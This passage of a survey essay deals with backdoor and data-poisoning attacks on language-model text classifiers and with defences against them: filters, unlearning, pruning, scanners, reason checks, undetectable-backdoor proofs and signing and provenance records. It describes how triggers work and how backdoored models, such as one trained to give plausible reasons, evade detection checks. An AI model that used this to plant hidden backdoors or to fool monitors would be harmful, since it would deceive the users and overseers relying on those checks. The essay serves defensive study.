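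Across twelve combinations of dataset and trigger, the defence reduced the average attack success rate from 93.29% to 14.29%. Average clean accuracy fell from 91.86% to 88.62%, but with the syntactic trigger on SST-2, clean accuracy fell from 90.55% to 70.26%, which would make the classifier close to useless. The hate speech results call for some caution because clean accuracy after the defence is exactly 89.54% for three triggers, and the same figure appears under two rival defences.

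*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* addresses a problem with gradient ascent, an older repair method that trains the model to give poisoned examples any label except the attacker's. This lowers the score of the target label and raises the scores of all the others, so the trigger may start to produce a different wrong label. A news classifier that used to label triggered stories "world" might now label them "sports". The attack success rate would be very low despite these errors, because it measures only how often triggered stories get the original target label.

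TICU, a new defence, pairs each clean text with a copy that contains the trigger and trains the model to treat the two alike. To catch cases where the trigger now leads to a different label, its evaluation compares the repaired model's accuracy on triggered text with that of a model retrained from scratch on clean data. TICU came closer to the retrained model than the best rival in 30 of 45 tests. For Llama-2 with the syntactic trigger on SST-2, the gap was 0.36 points, compared with 12.10 for the best rival. But most of the backdoor survived in Mistral with the same trigger on news, where the repaired model classified only 46.80% of triggered items correctly, compared with 78.50% for the retrained model.

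TICU needs the trigger to make these pairs, so it first uses CUBE to find the poisoned examples. The paper doesn't measure how many of them CUBE found, so it's hard to tell whether a failure such as Mistral's came from the search or the repair.

### A guarantee for short triggers

The evidence for all these methods comes from experiments with particular attacks. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack of a stated kind. Pei, Jia and colleagues (2024) propose one for text in *TextGuard*. A fixed rule assigns every word to one of several groups. The defender splits each training text into shorter texts, each containing only the words from one group, and trains a separate classifier for each group. The defender then splits any new text the same way, and the classifiers vote on its label.

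A trigger of $k$ words can appear in at most $k$ groups, so inserting it changes at most $k$ votes. If the leading label has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the result can't change as long as

$$n_1 - n_2 > 2k$$

If nine classifiers vote seven to two for a label, inserting a trigger of one or two words does not change that label. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger words or whether a backdoor exists.

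The guarantee is that the trigger won't change the label, but the label may still be wrong. The false labels stay in the training data and can make individual classifiers less accurate. Splitting the text also works poorly when it is short. An average SST-2 sentence has 19 words, so each of nine classifiers would get about two, and "not" and "good" would often end up in different groups. A defender can reduce this problem by using fewer groups, but then the guarantee covers fewer trigger words. The guarantee offers little protection against a syntactic trigger, which changes words throughout the sentence.

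### Repairing a downloaded model

Someone who downloads a finished model has no training data to filter, but can try to remove the parts of the model that hold the backdoor. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) removed attention heads, the components that a model such as BERT uses to relate each word to the others, on the assumption that heads contributing little on clean text may be serving the backdoor. Their best method against the syntactic trigger ranked the heads by how strongly the loss on clean data depended on them, removed the least important ones until accuracy was about to fall below 85%, and then trained the pruned model further on clean data.

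On SST-2, the pruned model labeled 31.71% of negative sentences with the syntactic trigger as positive, compared with 41.73% after the same clean training without pruning. But clean training at a higher learning rate reduced the figure to 33.35% without pruning, and that result varied by almost four points between runs. The pruning may therefore have added nothing. When the trigger was a writing style, the best pruning method and the higher learning rate gave nearly the same results, 28.11% and 28.22%.

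Clean fine-tuning worked better in these experiments than in *Hidden Killer*, where the syntactic trigger usually survived it. Chapagain and colleagues used a version of SST-2 with 60,570 training examples, nearly nine times as many as *Hidden Killer* used, which may explain much of the difference. A user with only a few thousand clean examples shouldn't expect the same result.

### Scanning a model for a backdoor

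A user may prefer to reject a backdoored model rather than repair it. A common way to detect one is trigger inversion, which searches for a small addition that pushes many texts towards the same label. The search is much harder in text than in images because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted a little at a time, so *BadLLM-TG* uses a language model to do it. The search can also find natural triggers that nobody planted.

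Another approach is to train a detector on the weights of many models, some clean and some deliberately backdoored. The final report of the US government's TrojAI program presents both approaches as the program's main detection methods, but also describes natural triggers as a complication and leaves several problems unsolved.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a more direct scanner for models that generate text. Such models tend to memorize their poisoned examples, so the scanner prompts a suspect model to reproduce pieces of its training data, then searches those pieces for strings that change the model's behavior as a trigger would. It needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim. However, a BERT classifier outputs only labels, so it cannot be prompted to reproduce its training data. Even in a model that generates text,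 a trigger based on sentence structure would be harder to recover than a fixed string.

### Checking incoming text

The operator of a suspect classifier can also try to stop triggers from reaching it. The best-known filter of this kind is ONION, which looks for words that don't belong. It uses a separate language model to measure the perplexity of the incoming text, then removes one word at a time and measures again. The suspicion score of word $i$ is the resulting fall in perplexity:

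$$s_i = \text{PPL}(x) - \text{PPL}(x \text{ without word } i)$$

Suppose a review containing "cf" has a perplexity of 900. Removing "cf" lowers the perplexity to 250, while removing any other word leaves it above 800. Because this drop of 650 is above the chosen threshold, ONION deletes "cf" and passes the rest of the review to the classifier.

Qi and colleagues tested ONION, which deletes out-of-place words, on BERT with SST-2. It reduced the success rate of inserted rare words from 100% to 40.30%, but that of the syntactic trigger only from 98.18% to 98.02%, because no single word in a paraphrased sentence is out of place. An inserted sentence still worked 81.31% of the time, because each of its words is predictable from its neighbors.

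The filter's effect on accuracy is less clear. In those tests, a clean BERT lost only 0.88 points. Cui and colleagues found that ONION cut the success rate of rare-word attacks further, to 20.50%, but lowered a clean model's accuracy by more than four points. They probably set a stricter threshold, which deletes more triggers but also more harmless words.

Since ONION works on single words, Qi and colleagues also tried rewriting the whole text before classifying it. One defence translated each sentence into Chinese and back into English using Google's translation service. The other rewrote each sentence in a very common structure, using the same paraphrasing program that had inserted the syntactic trigger.

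| Defence | Rare words (%) | Fixed sentence (%) | Syntactic (%) | Accuracy of a clean BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 98.18 | 92.20 |
| Translation and back | 49.94 | 53.79 | 91.64 | 85.11 |
| Common structure | 58.27 | 66.37 | 61.97 | 82.02 |

Rewriting sentences in a common structure was the only defence in these experiments that did much against the syntactic trigger, and a defender would have to suspect that trigger to choose it. It also lowered a clean model's accuracy by ten points, which is about 185 more mistakes on 1,821 sentences. Qi and colleagues call both defences impractical. The remaining attack success rates are hard to interpret, because a sentence that has been paraphrased twice may no longer have its original meaning.

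Other filters alter the incoming text and check whether the classifier's label changes. A triggered text tends to keep its label when the rest of the text changes, because the trigger determines the label. Cui and colleagues tested two such filters. STRIP let through almost everything. RAP caught many triggered texts but rejected about three quarters of ordinary news items. Their paper also reports that RAP cut the syntactic trigger's success rate on SST-2 from 86.08% to 31.58%, but this is probably a mistake, because another table shows RAP accepting 97% of the triggered texts.

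Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution*, change the text more selectively. They keep punctuation, rare words and the words that shape the sentence, such as "when" and "if", and replace the rest with words that the classifier strongly associates with a different label. In a sentence without a trigger, this should change the prediction. In their example, a backdoored model labelled "when you're in mind by heart, his story is in pain" positive. The label stayed the same after the method inserted "anger", "void" and "sucks", which suggests that the sentence's structure was determining it.

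Li and colleagues report that the method works against both syntactic and inserted triggers. It assumes that a trigger consists of grammatical words, punctuation or rare strings. If the trigger is a common noun or adjective, the method may replace it too and classify the text as clean.

### Asking the classifier for its reasons

A defender can also check the reasons that a language model gives for its labels. Liu and Zou ask the model for a label and a short summary of its reasons, then score how much of the summary comes from the text, based mainly on the share of its content words that also appear in the input. A backdoor trained only on false labels often produces the attacker's label with a summary that has little to do with the text. The defender uses 256 clean examples to set a threshold for the score and sends any input that falls below it to a human reviewer.

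The method worked well on ordinary attacks in four of the five tasks, where at most 1.9% of triggered texts got the attacker's label and passed the check. In the news task, 50.3% of texts containing one trigger got through with Qwen, compared with 1.0% with Mistral. The check flagged at most 3.7% of clean texts. All the triggers were inserted words or sentences, so the results don't show how the method would handle triggers based on syntax or style.

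Even a small false alarm rate can overwhelm reviewers. Suppose a service receives a million messages, 100 of which contain a backdoor trigger, and a defence flags 99% of those and 3% of the rest. Reviewers would get 99 triggered messages among about 30,000 harmless ones, and would still have to recognize the triggered ones as attacks.

To test the check against an attacker who knows about it, Liu and Zou trained a backdoored Qwen model to give plausible reasons. With 10% false alarms allowed, between 69% and 92% of triggered news items now got through. A more elaborate version asks the model to quote its evidence, then has it classify the quotes, the text without them, and separate parts of the text. This version let through between 46% and 63%, and still at least 43% when 20% false alarms were allowed. The extra checks rely on the compromised model to judge its own evidence, which can even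 be the trigger sentence.

### How researchers judge a defence

Many papers use the syntactic trigger on SST-2, so their results can be roughly compared. The results in the table are for BERT, but the poisoning rates and dataset versions differ. The figure for Trigger Breaker is the estimate from above, and the starting point for pruning is the model after ordinary clean fine-tuning.

| Defence | Source | Success without it (%) | Success with it (%) | Clean accuracy with it (%) |
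|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | Cui and colleagues | 86.08 | 45.61 | 91.32 |
| Trigger Breaker | Shen and colleagues | 98.18 | about 43 | 90.54 |
| Selected training subset | Zhao and Wressnegger | – | 12.7 | 91.7 |
| Generated triggers | *BadLLM-TG* | 94.56 | 14.36 | 70.26 |
| Contrastive unlearning | *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning* | – | 32.57 | 91.54 |
| Pruned attention heads | Chapagain and colleagues | 41.73 | 31.71 | 91.61 |
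| ONION | Qi and colleagues | 98.18 | 98.02 | 89.84 |
| Translation and back | Qi and colleagues | 98.18 | 91.64 | 80.64 |
| Common structure | Qi and colleagues | 98.18 | 61.97 | 79.28 |

A clean BERT gives the attacker's label to about 25% to 32% of the paraphrased sentences, so the target attack success rate for these defences is in that range rather than zero. Contrastive unlearning and pruning bring the rate down to about that level, so they may have removed nearly all of the backdoor, although their results look mediocre.

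The two lowest figures are better than a clean model should manage, so they need more explanation than the mediocre ones. The classifier in *BadLLM-TG* may have become biased towards "negative", which would lower both the attack success rate and the clean accuracy. That can't explain the 12.7% of Zhao and Wressnegger, whose model kept its accuracy. Their paraphrases may have been better, or their model may have been better at classifying bad ones. Testing a clean model on the same sentences would settle the question.

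Most of these tests also use a lot of poison, which makes it easier to find. CUBE was tested at a poisoning rate of 10%, and *BadLLM-TG* uses rates from 10% to 40%. A rare word can backdoor BERT at a rate below 0.1%. At that rate, the poisoned texts might be too few to form a cluster, and a language model could check thousands of examples without finding one that is poisoned. Zhao and Wressnegger tested ABCS on images at 1% and kept the attack success rate under 5%, but found the poison harder to separate from clean data.

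The choice of triggers makes the tests easier too. Most of the results come from rare words, a fixed sentence, one sentence structure and biblical style, and researchers who design a new defence know in advance that it will be tested against them. Few of the experiments involve an attacker who knows the defence, and TICU's evaluation leaves such attackers to future work. In Liu and Zou's results, a check that stopped nearly everything in most of the ordinary tests let through most of the triggered news items once the attacker prepared for it.

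Scanners for whole models have a similar weakness. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024), Yan, Mo and colleagues varied how intensively the attacker trained the backdoor. Detectors that did well on standard benchmarks did much worse when the training was more or less intensive than usual. A high benchmark score may therefore depend on how the benchmark's creators planted their backdoors.

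### Backdoors that provably escape detection

Better benchmarks would help, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no detector can catch every backdoor. The paper assumes an attacker who trains the model for a client and so has much more control than someone who supplies poisoned data.

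One backdoor construction works with any classifier. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If one part of an input is a valid signature for the rest, the model returns the attacker's label. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as the model without the backdoor. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find any difference between the two models. The proof assumes that forgery is infeasible, which the security of ordinary web traffic also depends on. The proof doesn't apply to a tester who can inspect the model for the signature check.

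Another construction withstands even that inspection, but only for certain simple models whose first layer consists of random numbers. The attacker draws those numbers from a subtly different distribution. A tester with all the weights and the training data still couldn't tell the backdoored model from a clean one without solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The proof doesn't cover BERT, which is not this kind of model.

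These results rule out a test that could certify any classifier as free of backdoors. They have much less bearing on the backdoors that ordinary training produces from poisoned data, and CUBE often finds these.

An undetectable backdoor may still be easy to disable. If its trigger is a digital signature, the signature is valid only for the exact text it covers, so rewording each message before classification would normally break it, even if nobody suspected a backdoor. In the experiments on film reviews, rewording lowered a clean model's accuracy by seven to ten points.

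## What provenance records and signatures can establish

Since no test can clear every suspect classifier, users might instead decide what to trust by its source. Qi and colleagues propose a trusted third party that would publish "authentic datasets and models with signatures". They expect new attacks even then, and they don't explain how the third party would decide which datasets to sign.

Much depends on what "authentic" means. It could refer to any of three properties:

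- **Integrity** means that the file has not changed since its release.
- **Origin** means that the user knows who released the file.
- **Benignity** means that a dataset contains no poisoned examples, or that a model contains no backdoor.

Signatures and similar tools can establish who published a file and whether it has changed since, but the owner of a classifier wants to know whether the file is clean. If a hired annotator mislabels a few hundred posts before a company releases a dataset, every user may receive exactly the file that the company released, and every copy will be poisoned. A dataset from an anonymous stranger may be clean. These tools help only to the extent that a known publisher's unchanged files are likely to be clean.

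### What each tool records

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one letter in one film review changes the hash, and it should be infeasible to construct a different file with the same hash. A developer who knows the hash of the original dataset can therefore check that a copy is identical. But the developer has to get the hash from a source the attacker can't alter. If a website lists it next to the download, someone who breaks into the site can replace both.

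A digital signature also establishes origin. The publisher signs with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format for signing all the files of a release together. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. For files $f_1, \dots, f_n$, the signing program lists each file's name and hash, then signs the list with the private key $k$:

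$$M = \{(\text{name}_i, H(f_i)) : i = 1, \dots, n\}, \qquad \sigma = \text{Sign}_k(M)$$

The user recomputes the hashes, compares them with $M$, and checks the signature $\sigma$ with the public key. If anyone has changed the weights, the configuration or any other listed file, the check fails.

A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this. Publishers often sign only the weights, while developers keep editing the templates that wrap a model's inputs. Signing the whole release and checking the signature whenever the model runs would prevent the attack, but this is rare on open model hosts.

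The user also has to know whose public key it is. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* instructs users to download the company's public certificate, which contains the key, from the same service that hosts its models. An attacker who took over that service could deceive users who hadn't kept a copy of the real certificate by supplying a false one along with a false model. Sigstore, a set of open-source signing tools, ties each signature to an account that the signer has logged in to and records the signature in a public log. Google (2025) explains that anyone can search the log for signatures on malicious files, and that an attacker can't secretly give one user a different model from everyone else.

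A build attestation is a signed statement of how a file was made. For a classifier, it could give the hashes of the training data, the starting weights, the training program and the finished model. The record would then cover what went into the model as well as who published it, so a user could see whether the model came from a dataset they had already inspected. But the statement is only as reliable as its signer, and an outsider would have to repeat the training to confirm it. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that there is still no efficient way to tie a model cryptographically to a verified record of its training data.

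A component inventory, or bill of materials, lists the datasets, models and software that make up a product. The CycloneDX inventory format has a version for machine learning. An inventory's information about origin is only the supplier's claim unless someone else checks it. Inventories are most useful after someone discovers that a dataset is poisoned, because a company can then look up which of its classifiers depend on it. Google hopes that signed records will eventually automate much of this work.

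### Four ways for poison to get in

None of these tools examines what a dataset teaches a model. The table shows how they perform in four cases.

| Case | Hash | Signature | Build attestation | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a dataset after its release | Detects the change if the user has the original hash | Detects the change | Detects it if the user compares the dataset with the recorded hash | Misses it |
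| Annotators poison the labels before the publisher signs | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, but helps to find affected models later |
| Pages on a list of web addresses change | Detects the change if the list has a hash for each page | Misses it unless the signed list includes those hashes | Can record what a developer downloaded, but not whether it was safe | Misses it |
| The publisher is dishonest | Misses it | Misses it, but identifies the publisher | Can expose a false account of the training if someone independent signs it | Misses it, since the publisher writes the inventory |

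Signatures work best against **alteration after release**. Suppose an attacker breaks into a host and replaces the SST-2 training file with one that contains 1,384 poisoned sentences, the number used in *Hidden Killer*. The attacker can't sign the new file as the publisher, so any user who checks the signature will reject it. But if the publisher once released a poisoned version and has since corrected it, the signature on the old file is still valid, and an attacker can offer that file to anyone who doesn't check the version.

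**Poisoned crowdsourced labels** pass every check because the publisher signs the dataset with the poison already in it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other US and allied agencies, recommends that anyone who revises a dataset sign the revision. Applied to labeling, this would help by showing which annotator supplied each label.

Suppose 300 annotators each label 200 posts, one of them labels every post falsely, and an inspector rereads five posts from each annotator. In You and Lowd's experiment, readers disagreed with about 7% of the labels on ordinary reviews. At that rate, the inspector would dispute about 105 honest labels along with the five false ones, and the false ones wouldn't stand out. If a record showed who assigned each label, the inspector could sort the disputed labels by annotator, find all five false ones under one name, and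 discard that person's other 195 labels too.

A more careful attacker would falsify only the labels of posts that contain the trigger. If 20 of the 200 posts contained it, a sample of five would miss all of them 59% of the time. The record would then mainly help to trace the rest of the poisoned data after someone had found some of it by other means.

Signing only a list of web addresses offers little protection, because the signature covers the addresses and labels but not what the pages contain when a developer downloads them. If the list includes a hash for each page, the developer can reject any page that has changed. But the hash also changes when a page's owner corrects a typo or resizes a picture, so it can't show whether a change is malicious. Images had changed on millions of the domains in LAION-400M, and Carlini and colleagues found no malicious cases among the small share they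 inspected. Strict checking would therefore discard a lot of harmless data to block a rare attack. That may be worthwhile for a large dataset, though more data is lost as the list ages.

The hashes also can't reveal poisoning that happened before the maintainer collected the data. If someone poisons a Wikipedia article just before the site makes a snapshot, later copies of that snapshot will contain the poisoned text and still match its hash.

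**A dishonest publisher** can train a toxicity detector with a backdoor, sign it and upload it without breaking into anything. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the publisher's signature on a backdoored file is as valid as an honest publisher's signature on a clean one. If an independent party carried out the training and signed a record of it, the publisher could no longer name a clean dataset while using another, but could still choose a poisoned dataset and name it accurately. A signature also provides a name to blame, which may deter a large company but is unlikely to deter someone with a newly opened account.

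### Rebuilding a file to check the publisher

Sometimes a user can repeat a publisher's work instead of trusting it. This can work well for ordinary software. In continuous tests of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, independent rebuilds reproduce more than 96% of its packages byte for byte. If a publisher secretly added something to a package, the rebuilt copy would not match.

Liu and Tsai looked for something similar in quantized language models. Quantizing a model means rounding its weights to fewer bits so that it fits on an ordinary computer. A third party often does the rounding, so the original developer's signature doesn't cover the file that people run. Anyone who knew exactly how the third party rounded the weights could check that file by rounding the signed original in the same way and comparing hashes.

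In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that use GGUF, a common format for quantized models. Two had no suitable file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the quantization. The format has no field for the details of the computer and compiler, and only 19 of the model descriptions gave the version of the quantization program.

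Published model files can sometimes be reproduced exactly if the records are detailed enough. For four repositories, Liu and Tsai tried to recreate the published files using only the information in the model descriptions, and none of the files in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format, matched. When they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact recipe for rounding each part of the model, seven of the eight quantized files they were trying to reproduce matched exactly on one common type of processor. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on all the machines they tested and raised the model's perplexity by only 0.06%. Better records and a shared setting could therefore make many of these files checkable with little loss in model quality.

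An exact match would rule out that the third party inserted a backdoor while rounding the weights, but it would provide no evidence about the developer's original weights. If those were malicious, an honest conversion would reproduce the malicious result. Liu and Tsai say their method cannot detect that case.

Training is much harder to repeat than rounding because it takes more computation, and small differences in hardware or in the order of the examples can change the final weights. A user who has the dataset and is willing to retrain a small classifier might as well use the new model instead of the publisher's. The user would then no longer have to trust the publisher's training, but would still depend on the dataset and the pre-trained weights.

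### Compilers and classifiers

Security researchers have faced a similar problem with compilers, which turn human-readable source code into programs a computer can run. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) describes how he altered a Unix compiler so that whenever it compiled the login command, it added a second password that only he knew.

Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen the alteration. Thompson therefore added a second one, which made the compiler recognize its own source code and insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new compiler. After compiling this version, he could delete the alterations from the source, and every later compiler built with it would still contain them, "with no trace in source anywhere". His moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

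In machine learning, the dataset corresponds to the source code, the training program and starting weights to the compiler, and the finished classifier to the compiled program. The comparison works best for downloaded pre-trained models. A developer who fine-tunes a backdoored BERT on clean reviews cannot find the backdoor by reading the reviews or checking a signature on them, just as reading the login command's source code would not have revealed the second password.

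The comparison is weaker for poisoned data, because the poison is in the classifier's "source", its training data, where a careful reader has some chance of finding it. But training data is harder to read than a compiler's source code. A line of code has a definite meaning, while one training example may have almost no effect on its own, and a clean-label example contains nothing false.

Thompson's alteration also copied itself perfectly, whereas clean fine-tuning can weaken or erase a backdoor in a text classifier. None of the attacks on text classifiers makes a model plant its own backdoor in the next model. The nearest case is an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a language model wrote new training examples based on poisoned ones, and the new examples still planted the backdoor. But that language model had not been tampered with, and the poison came from the examples it was copying.

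The main difference is in the remedy. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes how to check a suspect compiler with an unrelated one. The tester uses the unrelated compiler to compile the suspect's source code, then uses the resulting program to compile the same source again. If that source did produce the suspect compiler, the second program should match the suspect compiler byte for byte. To pass the test, an attacker would also need to have planted a matching alteration in the unrelated compiler.

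Wheeler's test has no exact equivalent for classifiers, because two training runs rarely produce the same weights, even when nobody has tampered with either. A developer could fine-tune pre-trained models from two unrelated suppliers on the same data and compare the labels they give. But two classifiers without backdoors, each with two classes and an error rate of 9%, could disagree on as many as 18% of texts, so a disagreement would not prove that either had a backdoor. Poison in the shared dataset could also affect both models without causing any disagreement. Even Wheeler's test establishes only that a program matches its source code, which someone still has to check for malicious code.

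Developers of text classifiers cannot follow Thompson's moral literally, because nobody can write all the text that a language model learns from. They have to trust other people's work, so they need to decide whose work to trust and what to check for themselves.

### What authorities and standards bodies ask for

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, approved in March 2025, is voluntary guidance. According to the OECD, it pairs each category of attack with countermeasures and discusses their limitations. An earlier edition, according to the security company Venafi, recommended both thorough cleaning of the training data and records of provenance and integrity to defend against poisoning that degrades a model.

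The joint guidance that NSA released on May 22, 2025 goes into more detail. Its authors include two other US agencies, CISA and the FBI, and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They advise organizations to:

- keep a signed record of every change to a dataset, in a form that allows additions but no deletions
- check hashes when storing and transferring data
- sign the original data and each revision
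- inspect a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting it, then sign the accepted copy
- consider requiring dataset and model providers to certify that their systems are free from known compromised data.

Because of the word "known", a provider can honestly sign the certificate for a dataset with a backdoor that nobody has found, which makes the certificate much easier to give and much less valuable. The guidance describes a similar limit for signed metadata on images and other media, quoting a warning that this information alone can't show a consumer whether the content is true.

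Technical standards are at an earlier stage. Google and its partners released the first stable version of their signing software in April 2025, and OpenSSF published its signing format that June. The format can cover datasets as well as models, but Maruseac and colleagues describe adding details of the training data as later work with the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. CoSAI's board approved *Signing ML Artifacts*, a paper on tamper-proof records for machine learning, in September 2025. Liu and Tsai describe a draft that one contributor submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft, which has not been adopted as a standard, would record the hashes of the original weights, the quantized file and the quantization tool.

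Unlike guidance, the European Union's AI Act is law. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data or pre-trained components. The article doesn't mention signatures or provenance, so a provider could try to comply by filtering data, testing models, keeping records or a combination of these. Backup and fail-safe plans also count as ways of making a system robust.

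That rule does not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 to products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

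A classifier that sorts job applications may therefore have to meet the rule on poisoning, but spam filters and ordinary sentiment classifiers are not in any of the listed areas. A related rule, already in force since August 2025, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary gives developers who build on those models some information about where the data came from, but it is far too coarse to reveal a few hundred poisoned examples.

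### What model hosts do in practice

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) provides a baseline from before the OpenSSF format existed. It reports 2023 figures for signatures on Hugging Face and three software hosts, excluding projects with fewer than five versions.

| Host | Content | Signed (%) | Of these, valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java software | 97.1 | 72.9 |
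| Docker Hub | Packaged applications | 1.0 | 100 |
| PyPI | Python software | 0.2 | 48.4 |
| Hugging Face | Models | 0.1 | 23.9 |

On Hugging Face, contributors signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million updates, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. Of the four hosts studied, only Maven Central requires signatures. Large attacks on software suppliers had no discernible effect on how often people signed, so a host's rules probably matter much more than warnings.

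Invalid signatures usually resulted from poor maintenance. On Maven Central, more than 99% of the failures involved key problems, such as expired or missing keys. Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' keys, so the researchers couldn't determine why signatures failed there. Harmless failures are still a security problem, because users who see them often may learn to ignore a serious one.

Adoption has grown since then, at least among large companies. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025. Its example of a signed model is a version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature shows that NVIDIA released this copy, but not what data Meta used to train the model.

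Sources differ on how far Kaggle, Google's host for models and datasets, has adopted the format. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes it as already integrated there, while the security company HiddenLayer, which helped to write the specification, says only that Kaggle is "actively adopting" it.

A signature also has no effect unless someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies load models onto their servers, found that publishers such as NVIDIA do sign, but operators still have to set up the checks by hand. At an industry meeting in September 2024, recorded in *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), participants raised the more basic question of how to know that a version of Llama on Hugging Face really was a version of Llama.

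### Whether provenance should come first

Google recommends starting with signatures because nobody can tell what a model does by inspecting its weights. This is a good argument, since detectors often fail against unfamiliar triggers and well-informed attackers. A signature check gives a definite answer in seconds and works even against triggers that nobody has thought of yet. Google adds the important condition that the system where the developer trained the model must be trustworthy.

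That condition leaves out a good deal. Let $p$ be the chance that a file was already poisoned when its publisher released it, and $t$ the chance that someone poisoned it afterwards. If the two are independent, a user who checks nothing faces a risk of

$$1 - (1-p)(1-t)$$

Verifying a file's signature reduces $t$ to roughly zero but leaves $p$ unchanged. The table uses invented figures to compare this check with a detector that catches only half of all poisoned files and raises no false alarms. It shows the chance that an accepted file is poisoned, assuming the user rejects any file that fails a check.

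| | Careful publisher | Unknown uploader |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned before release | 0.1% | 10% |
| Poisoned after release | 1% | 1% |
| Risk with no checks | 1.1% | 10.9% |
| Risk with a signature check | 0.1% | 10% |
| Risk with the detector | 0.55% | 5.8% |
| Risk with both | 0.05% | 5.3% |

A valid signature removes most of the risk when a file comes from a careful publisher, but very little when it comes from an unknown uploader, where even a poor detector does better. Advice to check provenance first is therefore sound if it means choosing a careful publisher and then checking the signature, but much weaker if it means accepting any file with a valid signature.

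Open web data is closer to the case of the unknown uploader, because a dataset may combine pages from millions of sites and nobody can vouch for all of their owners. The NSA guidance warns users not to assume that such datasets are clean. Signatures also would not have stopped the spammers who reported their own mail as "not spam". The false labels came from real accounts through the proper channel, so the provider could have signed the resulting dataset without misstating its origin. Bursztein's recommended limit on each user's contributions would have been more useful.

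Another concern is that demands for provenance burden small developers most. Signing software is free and needs only a couple of commands. The 2024 comparison of software hosts found that, outside Maven Central, projects that had signed once were about 40 times as likely to sign again as projects in general were to sign. The researchers take this as evidence that getting started is the main barrier, but it may also mean that some maintainers care about signing and others don't.

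Proving where the data came from is likely to take much more work than signing a model. A two-person company that fine-tunes BERT can sign its classifier in a minute, but it has no way to certify the text that others used to pre-train BERT. If customers insist on formal certificates, they may buy only from large suppliers with the staff to produce them. Users would then depend more on a few publishers, and a poisoned release from one of them would reach more people.

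European lawmakers have tried to reduce this kind of burden. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amended AI Act extends simplified documentation and lighter conformity assessments, previously available only to small and medium-sized companies, to larger firms with fewer than 750 employees. This makes compliance cheaper but doesn't tell those firms more about the data used to train the models they download.

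Neither signatures nor detectors can eliminate the risk, which is a reason to limit what a classifier can decide alone. A moderation service could have a person review posts that draw several user complaints, even if the classifier labels them acceptable. A company could require a second check before closing a serious security alert. These limits work whether the error comes from a backdoor, an adversarial example or an ordinary mistake.

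Such limits require people to do some of the work that the classifier was supposed to save, but random checks can keep the amount small. Suppose a mail provider has people review a random 1% of the messages that its filter labels "not spam". If a spammer sends 300 messages with the trigger, there is only about a 5% chance that reviewers see none of them. A reviewer may take the first one for an ordinary mistake, but several similar messages would be harder to dismiss. An attacker who needs only one message to get through would escape review 99% of the time, so where a single wrong label could do serious damage, every decision needs a second check.
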